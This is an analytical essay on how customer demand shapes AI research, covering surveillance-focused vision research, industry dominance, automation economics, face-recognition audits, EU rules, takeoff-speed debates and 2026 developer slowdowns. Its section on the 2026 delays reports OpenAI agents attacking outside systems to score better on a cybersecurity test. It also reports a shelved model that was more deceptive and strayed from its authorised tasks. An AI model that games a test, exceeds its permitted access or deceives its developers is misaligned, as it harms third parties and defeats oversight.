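One can read this history as showing that sector demand drives general AI. Banks and software companies now pay billions of dollars for general-purpose models, and developers want more of that money. Constantin (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that a memo from Brockman had made "time-discounted revenue" OpenAI's guiding measure. Anthropic would also struggle to meet $800 billion of commitments without customers.

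Another possibility is that finance, biometrics and robotics mostly use advances that others funded. Convolutional networks, gaming chips and transformers all came from outside these sectors, or at least got most of their development funding elsewhere. Investors also funded large language models well before banks bought many of them.

The second reading fits the period up to about 2023 better. Work on reading cheques and recognising faces contributed useful methods, but there is little evidence that general AI would have stalled without it. Since then, customers have become a main source of money, which makes the first reading much more plausible. But it applies mostly to customers who buy help with programming and office work, and much less to those who buy price forecasts, face recognition or robots.

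As a rough estimate from the ten-industry example, if finance made up a fifth of demand for general-purpose models and stopped buying them, the developer would spend about 28 percent less on the core. Losing a customer with half a percent of demand, similar to Jane Street's share in the spending comparison, would reduce core spending by less than 1 percent. Investors could limit either cut for as long as they were willing to fund the developer, and they already cover about half of OpenAI's costs.

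## How does sector money steer the direction of AI research?

AI customers can influence which problems researchers work on as well as how much research they do. This influence is hard to observe in secretive trading firms but easier to observe in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Most vision researchers publish their work, and the buyers include police forces, armies, shops and car makers.

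In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers published at a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They also reviewed 100 papers and 100 patents by hand, and 90 percent of those papers and 86 percent of those patents involved extracting data about people, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* Some dealt with detecting faces and limbs, others with following people through everyday activities or analysing homes, streets and offices.

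With samples of 100, each percentage could be off by about eight points, which would still leave a large majority. The study also found that five times as many papers contributed to surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. This increase is harder to interpret because the field itself grew enormously. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) describes how vision conferences grew from small university seminars in the 1980s to events with more than 12,000 attendees by 2024.

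### What counts as surveillance research?

A count from CSET, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, seems to contradict these figures. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, used a program that picks out research tasks from titles and abstracts. They applied it to roughly 260,000 English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019 and looked for six tasks:

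- recognising faces
- recognising the same person on different cameras
- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

Only about 14,000 papers, or 5.5 percent, mentioned any of these terms. The share would still have been below 7 percent if broader terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety" had been included.

Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. Suppose a team publishes a paper on improving object detection and tests its method on street scenes with pedestrians. Kalluri and colleagues would count the paper because the program extracts data about people, but CSET would leave it out because object detection also finds cars and dogs. General tasks like this appeared in about half of the vision papers from 2019.

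Kalluri and her co-author Myra Cheng told 404 Media, in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, that vision papers often call people "objects", so a program that scans only titles and abstracts can miss work on tracking them. But software that measures how a patient walks extracts data about a person without spying on anyone. The 90 percent figure is closer to the share of research that could help someone watch people, while the 6 percent figure is closer to the share that is openly about doing so.

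### Did the money come first?

Neither count shows that money set the direction. Patents cite papers that already exist, and a company can patent a use the researchers never had in mind. Researchers also have other reasons to work with pictures of people, such as how plentiful they are on the web. A convincing test would need demand to change for a reason unrelated to the research, as demand for drugs did when the baby boomers aged.

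China offers a rough check because its police bought face recognition on a large scale in those years. If police purchases strongly shaped published research, surveillance should make up an unusually large share of Chinese vision papers. Acharya and colleagues put that share at 6 percent in both 2015 and 2019. In 2019 it was 4 percent in the United States and the European Union, and 7 to 8 percent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

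Chinese researchers wrote 56 percent of the papers on recognising a person across several cameras, a subject that grew from 150 papers a year to almost 600. Police demand may therefore have influenced which surveillance problems researchers chose without increasing surveillance's share of the field. Even on this subject, the most cited paper of 2019 suggested that general methods for training neural networks had helped more than methods designed for the task.

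Conference sponsorship shows more directly where companies put their money. Garcia and Katirai listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found military ties for 29 percent and surveillance ties for another 15 percent. They argue that sponsors are in a good position to influence research, but acknowledge that their data show only correlation.

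The timing suggests that surveillance companies followed the research. They were almost absent from the early sponsor lists and became more common from about 2014, when deep learning was making face recognition much more accurate. Sponsorship was also cheap, at £5,000 to £17,500 for one conference in 2020. Military money is more likely to have come before the research, since more than 78 percent of the few sponsors of the main American conference from 2009 to 2011 had military ties.

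### Company and university research

Companies can also steer research by employing the researchers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented industry's growing role in AI research in *Science* in 2023, and summarised their findings in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. Companies recruited nearly 70 percent of people with AI doctorates in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. In 2021, their image recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Across 20 standard tests, companies, alone or with a university, had the leading model 26 percent of the time in 2013 and 90 percent in 2022.

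The gap has since widened. In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models counted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while universities produced one on their own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of companies' leading supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year from 2019 to March 2025, compared with 1.9-fold for government and academic ones. Universities still produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, compared with industry's 11.5 percent. Their researchers can work on unfashionable ideas, but few can test them at the scale of a leading model.

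Companies may also work on a narrower range of ideas. A firm has a reason to choose the research that pays soonest, and it captures only part of the benefit of keeping an alternative method alive. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on preprints, papers that researchers post online before formal review. They used a program to sort the papers into topics and measured diversity in several ways. One measure adds up, over every pair of topics,

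p(i) · p(j) · d(i, j)

where p is the share of research on each topic and d is how different the two topics are. If research divides equally between two topics at a distance of 1, the result is 0.25. A 90–10 split gives 0.09, and an equal split between two similar topics at a distance of 0.2 gives only 0.05.

In samples of equal size, research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. The evidence was weaker when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each had published. Companies' research was less diverse in eight of the nine simplest versions of that comparison, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The organisations with the least diverse research included Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft. A leading university may therefore resemble a leading company more than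 it resembles a small university.

Companies and universities differed more clearly in their subjects. Companies did relatively more work on recommendations, advertising and chips, while universities did more on medical scans, health care, law and ethics. Universities also did relatively more work on driverless vehicles, even though companies were spending billions on them. The most active companies in the data were Google, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and Facebook, so these results are better evidence about the influence of search and advertising money than about that of money from trading, face recognition or robots.

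AI research as a whole became more diverse after 2012, but this stopped around 2017. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that the field has since concentrated on fewer themes, most clearly at ACL, a leading conference on natural language processing. But researchers also converge on whatever works, regardless of who funds them. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that topics in computer science were converging well before 2022, and that the trend has slowed slightly since 2021.

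Most papers at the top conferences do not report company funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) checked the funding statements of nearly 50,000 papers. The share that acknowledged money from a company rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Public bodies and charities funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The company figures are a lower bound on company influence, since company employees may have no grant to acknowledge.

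### Replacing workers or helping them

Customers can profit from technology that does little for society, such as systems built to trade a few microseconds before competitors. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that this also happens when firms automate work. In their 2019 paper *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, they distinguish automation, in which a machine takes over a task, from technology that makes workers more productive or gives them new tasks. They think firms put too much of their research into automation.

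Their argument depends on the difference between what a worker costs the firm and what the work costs society. The warehouse robot that succeeds at 96 percent of its picks saves its owner $6 an hour when labour costs $30. Suppose $6 of that $30 is tax and another $6 is pay above what the worker's time would be worth elsewhere, perhaps because of a minimum wage or a union agreement. The government receives the tax and the worker receives the extra pay, so neither is a cost to society, and an hour of this labour costs society only $18.

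The robot needs 24 minutes of help an hour, so it replaces 36 minutes of labour, worth $10.80 to society. It costs $12 an hour, so society loses $1.20 an hour while its owner gains $6. If the robot succeeded 99 percent of the time, the owner would gain $15 and society would gain $4.20. The harm comes from robots that are only just good enough to buy. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" because they displace workers without making production much cheaper.

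Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent, but equipment and software at only about 5 percent after the tax reform of 2017. This gap could distort what firms research as well as what they buy. Hémous and colleagues found that firms patent more automation technology when their customers' labour becomes more expensive, and a tax on labour can have the same effect as a higher wage.

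Other economists point out that automation lowers costs, which can bring a firm more customers and lead it to hire. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that French manufacturers employed more people after they automated. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge also found growth at French firms that adopted robots, but competitors lost so many jobs that employment in the industry fell overall, a decline that would not show up in a study of only the firms with robots.

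Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb question whether technology that replaces workers can be separated from technology that helps them. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which hurt those drivers but let many other people earn money by driving. There are also standard arguments for taxing equipment lightly, since low taxes encourage investment that can raise wages later.

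A mediocre robot could still be worth the loss of $1.20 an hour if its work provides the revenue and data that produce the 99 percent robot sooner. The tax gap is real, but it is much harder to show that the gap has pushed AI research too far towards automation, because nobody can observe what firms would have funded under different taxes.

### Auditing face analysis

Outside critics who aren't customers can also change which errors a company works on. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men, but about 21 to 35 percent of the darker-skinned women.

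Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the companies' current versions, and added products from Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in 2019:

| Errors on darker-skinned women | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

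Microsoft's errors on about 270 darker-skinned women fell from roughly 56 to four. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, considers the first audit essential in giving the companies a reason to improve. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos support this, because progress across the whole industry should have helped them as well. But nobody had tested those two products earlier, so they may also have been improving. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, so it can't show how much the programs improved on other kinds of picture. The programs only guessed gender, so the results don't measure how well they would identify individuals.

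Microsoft's large, quick improvement suggests the errors had not been especially hard to fix. A customer who sees only an average error rate cannot reward a company for reducing errors in one group. The audits made those errors public and let buyers compare rival products. NIST now publishes a separate table of how face recognition accuracy differs between demographic groups, which gives developers another ranking to compete on.

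Companies that sell surveillance also benefit from fairer systems. In 2020 AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company, offered €2,000 in prizes for a contest to reduce bias by gender and skin colour. The contest drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions, so a small sum directed a lot of work. According to Garcia and Katirai, AnyVision's main clients include Israeli authorities, and its systems operate across the occupied Palestinian territories. They argue that a company that monitors Arab communities has an obvious interest in making face recognition work better on people who aren't white.

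### Withdrawals from police sales

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three of the audited companies pulled back from selling face recognition to police. IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

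These decisions cost little for companies that earned most of their money elsewhere. Specialists such as Idemia and Clearview AI would have given up a much larger share of their business, and they kept selling. Police demand therefore moved to other suppliers, and the best algorithms in NIST's tests continued to improve. A larger change came in November 2021, when Facebook shut down the photo-tagging feature that had motivated DeepFace and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

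### The European Union's limits

A law can close a market to every supplier at once. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition to identify people in public places, with three main exceptions:

- searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life
- finding suspects in serious crimes

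Even then, the country must have a law permitting such use, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each case in advance. The Act also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the web or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Breaking these bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

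Police can still search recorded video for a suspect under stricter conditions. The Act classes systems for this as high-risk and sets requirements for their accuracy, training data and human oversight. Those requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The high-risk rules on biometrics don't cover software that only confirms people are who they claim to be, for example when they log in to a bank account.

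This gives developers a commercial reason to work on confirming identities instead of searching crowds. The Union is also creating demand for biometrics through its new border system, which in October 2025 began recording the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the bloc. It is unclear how much developers have changed their research in response.

The EU AI Act still leaves some customers for live facial recognition. As Garcia and Katirai point out, it exempts military uses, so an army may use kinds of vision software that the Act bans for civilians. It also does not stop a European company from selling live face search to police outside the EU. A developer that improves its algorithm for border gates may also improve it for street cameras.

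## Does steady demand make AI progress smoother and harder to stop?

If customers pay for every small improvement, developers have a reason to sell each version as soon as it is slightly better than the last. Large jumps should then be rare, because somebody will usually have sold a slightly worse version first. Progress should also be hard to stop, since a developer that pauses loses customers to its rivals.

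### The slightly worse version

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for smooth progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He thought AGI was more likely to come from a continuous acceleration spread across many groups than from a breakthrough in a small one, because a slightly worse version of anything is easier to build, so somebody will probably build that version first.

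The same argument applies to investment, since a sudden jump requires every investor to have passed up the profits from earlier systems. If a company can raise $10 billion to train a system that could take over the world, somebody could have raised $5 billion six months earlier to train a weaker one that transforms the economy, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.

Smooth progress can still be very fast. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In a 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed AI research whose doubling time shrinks from 12 months to 6 and then 3. If the doubling time kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months, so something would have to interrupt the pattern before then.

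Christiano also expects fewer jumps where people already spend a lot. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo leapt ahead in 2016 partly because a large, rich team was competing with individual programmers and small groups. Such a leap is harder in an industry that has already paid for the cheap improvements. Even so, he put the chance of a sudden takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

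The economist Robin Hanson, who defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2008, asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few big advances. He thinks most of the value of innovation comes from many small ones and sees little reason to expect AI to be different. Part of his evidence is that citations are spread among papers in much the same way in every field, after adjusting for each field's average. But a paper can be widely cited without improving any product.

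### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 historical trends, such as ship size and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

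On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any year, or 1 percent per decade, but the jumps made up 14 percent of all the progress. The figures differ so much because some trends progressed slowly for centuries. If AI makes centuries' worth of progress in a decade, the 14 percent figure is the better guide. Both figures are probably too high for a typical technology, since AI Impacts mostly chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

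Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a large jump. Chess programs improved very smoothly. The 2012 network that revived convolutional networks was only a few years ahead of earlier progress in its image recognition contest, although that contest had a short history.

Some of the large jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 one had the range, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Somebody who had followed both range and speed could have predicted the jump.

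Other jumps happened where there had been little demand for progress. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but hardly worth building, because it couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged two large jumps per trend, compared with 0.3 for other measures. This fits the idea that demand smooths progress, but Grace leaves open whether jumps are rarer when people put more effort into a measure.

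### Overlooked methods and chain reactions

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that investors often don't know which method will work. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could find out but few know. An industry can spend a trillion dollars on AI and still leave one crucial approach to a small team. Before the Wright brothers flew, people had invested heavily in ships and trains, but that didn't produce an aeroplane that flew 80 percent as well as theirs.

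Face recognition partly supports Yudkowsky. Customers were already paying for better accuracy, but errors fell slowly until developers adopted convolutional networks, a published method that banks had long used to read cheques. Some of the delay was unavoidable because the networks needed faster chips and more photographs. Errors then fell about four times as fast. The pace changed suddenly, but slightly worse versions were on sale along the way. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a jump.

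Yudkowsky also argues that a small technical change can have a very large effect. When an atom splits in a nuclear reactor, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each one causes. After n generations, a single split has led to

kⁿ

new ones. At k = 0.999, one split leads to about a thousand in total and the reaction dies out. At k = 1.001, the reaction is about 22,000 times as strong after 10,000 generations and still growing. AI that improves AI may have a similar threshold, below which each round of improvement leads to a smaller one.

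Christiano answers that a system able to improve itself explosively in a month would come before one able to do it in a day, and would take off first. Yudkowsky's comparison also depends heavily on the length of a generation. At k = 1.001, a reaction takes about 700 generations to double. Neutrons get through those very quickly, but a new AI model takes months, so an AI system that had only just crossed the threshold would look slow. The comparison is stronger if AI greatly shortens the generations or if a small design change raises k well above 1.

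Christiano and Yudkowsky both made guesses in 2021 that we can now check. Christiano thought income from AI coding assistants might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. The assistants improved gradually, but income grew far faster than he guessed. Anthropic, which earns much of its money from programming, increased its revenue roughly a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025. Yudkowsky had said that if income jumped anywhere, he would bet on it happening in a lightly regulated business such as coding. But he also thought his view nearly ruled out trillions of dollars of AI investment before dangerous systems arrived, and the largest technology companies have now committed that much.

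### How each payoff affects smoothness

When profit depends on outperforming competitors, many companies have a reason to pursue every small gain, so the best available system should improve fairly steadily. Each company's income can still fluctuate. On OpenRouter, a leading model version lost half its share of revenue in twelve weeks while total spending kept growing. In trading, outsiders can't check whether progress is smooth because the firms hide their methods.

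Cost-saving payoffs also reward small steps, but progress may slow as errors run out, as it seems to have done with police mugshots.

When a product is worth buying only above a certain level of performance, smooth technical progress can produce a sudden rush of customers. In the warehouse example, a robot that costs $12 an hour starts to pay for itself at a 96 percent success rate if wages are $20 an hour, and at 93 percent if they are $40. If its failure rate halves every year, it gets from 93 to 96 percent in about ten months. Customers across that whole range of wages would start wanting the robot within those ten months, even though it improved no faster than before.

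AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a reason why the value of a technology may grow smoothly even when its performance jumps. In its example, a gun is a hundred times more useful if it fires bullets slightly faster than 500 metres a second. Gun makers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed early. The bullets suddenly get much faster, but the gun is so expensive that the buyer gains little at first.

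Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. Per kilogram, the first ones were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, while the best earlier explosives were about twice as powerful as TNT. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. This offers some reassurance to economists who expect smooth growth, but much less to people worried about what a new system can do, regardless of its cost.

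### The expert-systems collapse

Commercial demand for AI has collapsed before. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that apply large numbers of if-then rules collected from human specialists. One of the first successes, XCON, worked out which parts belonged in each order at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* reports that XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

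Many of these programs ran on specialised computers for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Symbolics and a few other companies sold the machines for tens of thousands of dollars each. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for much less money, and a market worth roughly half a billion dollars collapsed within about a year. Researchers partly benefited, because their computers got cheaper.

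The decline of expert systems did more damage. They failed in situations their developers hadn't foreseen, and their rules went out of date. XCON had more than 6,000 rules by 1987, and engineers changed about half of them every year as the company's products changed. At $500 a change, that would cost $1.5 million a year to keep the system accurate. A company that saved $40 million could easily afford this, but one with equally complicated products and savings of $1 million could not. The early successes were therefore a misleading guide to how many other customers would benefit.

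Thousands of customers in different industries had bought the same kind of technology and ran into the same problems, so many of them gave up at about the same time. Having so many customers, rather than one government agency, therefore protected AI companies less than one might expect. DARPA cut its AI funding too. The journalist Harvey Newquist counted more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or sold themselves by the end of 1993.

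Research on other methods continued during the slump. Bell Laboratories developed neural networks for reading cheques, and IBM worked on statistical speech recognition. Having a range of methods seems to have protected AI better than having a range of customers. Today nearly all customers depend on neural networks, and many rent the same few models, so a shared weakness could again affect them together. But their tools are much more general than expert systems, and a single improved model can serve all of them without new rules for each.

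### Building ahead of customers

In 2026, some AI spending depends on sales that companies hope to make later. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta have negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses generate. The commitments of more than $3 trillion cover future spending by Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and include leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

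Companies that build for expected growth can cut their spending sharply even while sales are rising. Economists call this the accelerator effect. If each dollar of annual AI sales needs $2 worth of data centres, companies build another $100 billion of capacity when sales grow from $100 billion to $150 billion. If sales then grow to only $180 billion, they need $60 billion more. Construction falls by 40 percent even though sales rise by a fifth. Replacing old chips would soften the fall, but debts and long leases would make it harder for companies to cope.

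Alphabet and Meta can fall back on profitable advertising businesses. OpenAI is more exposed, because its customers cover only about half of its costs. A loss of confidence would probably slow the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones, because the data centres and trained models would still exist. Surviving companies might even get compute more cheaply.

### The cost of slowing alone

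A developer can also choose to slow down, and the cost depends on how the model earns or saves money. If a bank waits six weeks to install a fraud model that saves $2 million a year, it loses about $230,000, and no other bank gains. A seller of general-purpose models that waits loses customers to its rivals. At the rate seen on OpenRouter, a leading version would lose about 29 percent of its remaining share of revenue if it went another six weeks without a replacement. Companies whose customers switch less easily would lose less.

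Rivals can get stuck in a race that none of them wants. For example, two developers might each earn $10 billion a year if both went slowly. If only one of them races, it takes $4 billion of the other's sales. Each firm that races also costs both firms $2 billion in accidents, lawsuits and lost trust.

| One firm's earnings | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm slows | $10 billion | $4 billion |
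| Firm races | $12 billion | $6 billion |

Suppose racing earns each of two AI firms $2 billion more than slowing down, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and earn $6 billion each, although they would earn $10 billion each if both slowed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term "prisoner's dilemma" to AI companies in this situation. A law that fined each firm $3 billion for racing would solve the problem by making slowing $1 billion more profitable, whatever the rival does. Both firms would then slow, and neither would lose customers to the other.

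Companies usually can't write such a rule themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The rule also has to cover everyone who could take the customers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI progress.

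Competition can reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the two-firm example, slowing would be worthwhile if it attracted staff and customers worth more than $2 billion. Amodei gives no figures for the size of this effect, and he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies to cut corners.

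### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training after a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face. A group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only a month or two longer for an upgrade.

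On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

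Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week pause on pretraining very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That may be true of Anthropic's commercial position, but the effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the pause as postponing these capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so better methods may be ready when pretraining starts.

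Amodei also wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide.

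Withholding a new model from researchers for a waiting period has a limited effect because they can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If progress is as smooth as Christiano expects, a developer gives up little by withholding its newest model, but also delays progress very little. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each fission causes fewer further fissions, whereas a waiting period mostly makes each generation of models take longer, so improvements still compound, but more slowly.

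Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of its delay, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it shows that a leading company can announce a delay without immediately losing investors' confidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that temporary changes were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Such pacing would also remove most of the commercial penalty for slowing alone.

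### Limits on models and limits on uses

Delaying a general-purpose model affects every sector that builds on it, though banks and robot makers can keep using the versions they have. The delay has little effect on systems that companies develop separately. If Anthropic delays a model, Jane Street can still train its own models to forecast prices, and Idemia can still improve its border gates.

Limiting AI in one sector stops a particular use but barely affects general AI. For example, when California barred Waymo from freeways, passengers lost some of their rides, but chatbot developers were unaffected. A sector limit could slow general models only if it removed a large share of their revenue. A ban on AI programming tools might do that, but the European Union's restrictions on live face recognition will not.

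A government can also enforce limits on AI uses in its own market fairly easily, because it doesn't need other countries to agree. A Chinese company that wants to sell face recognition to European police has to follow European law, wherever it trained the system. But slowing the development of general-purpose models worldwide requires other countries' cooperation, because an American law on training does not bind a laboratory in China, which can use the time to catch up.
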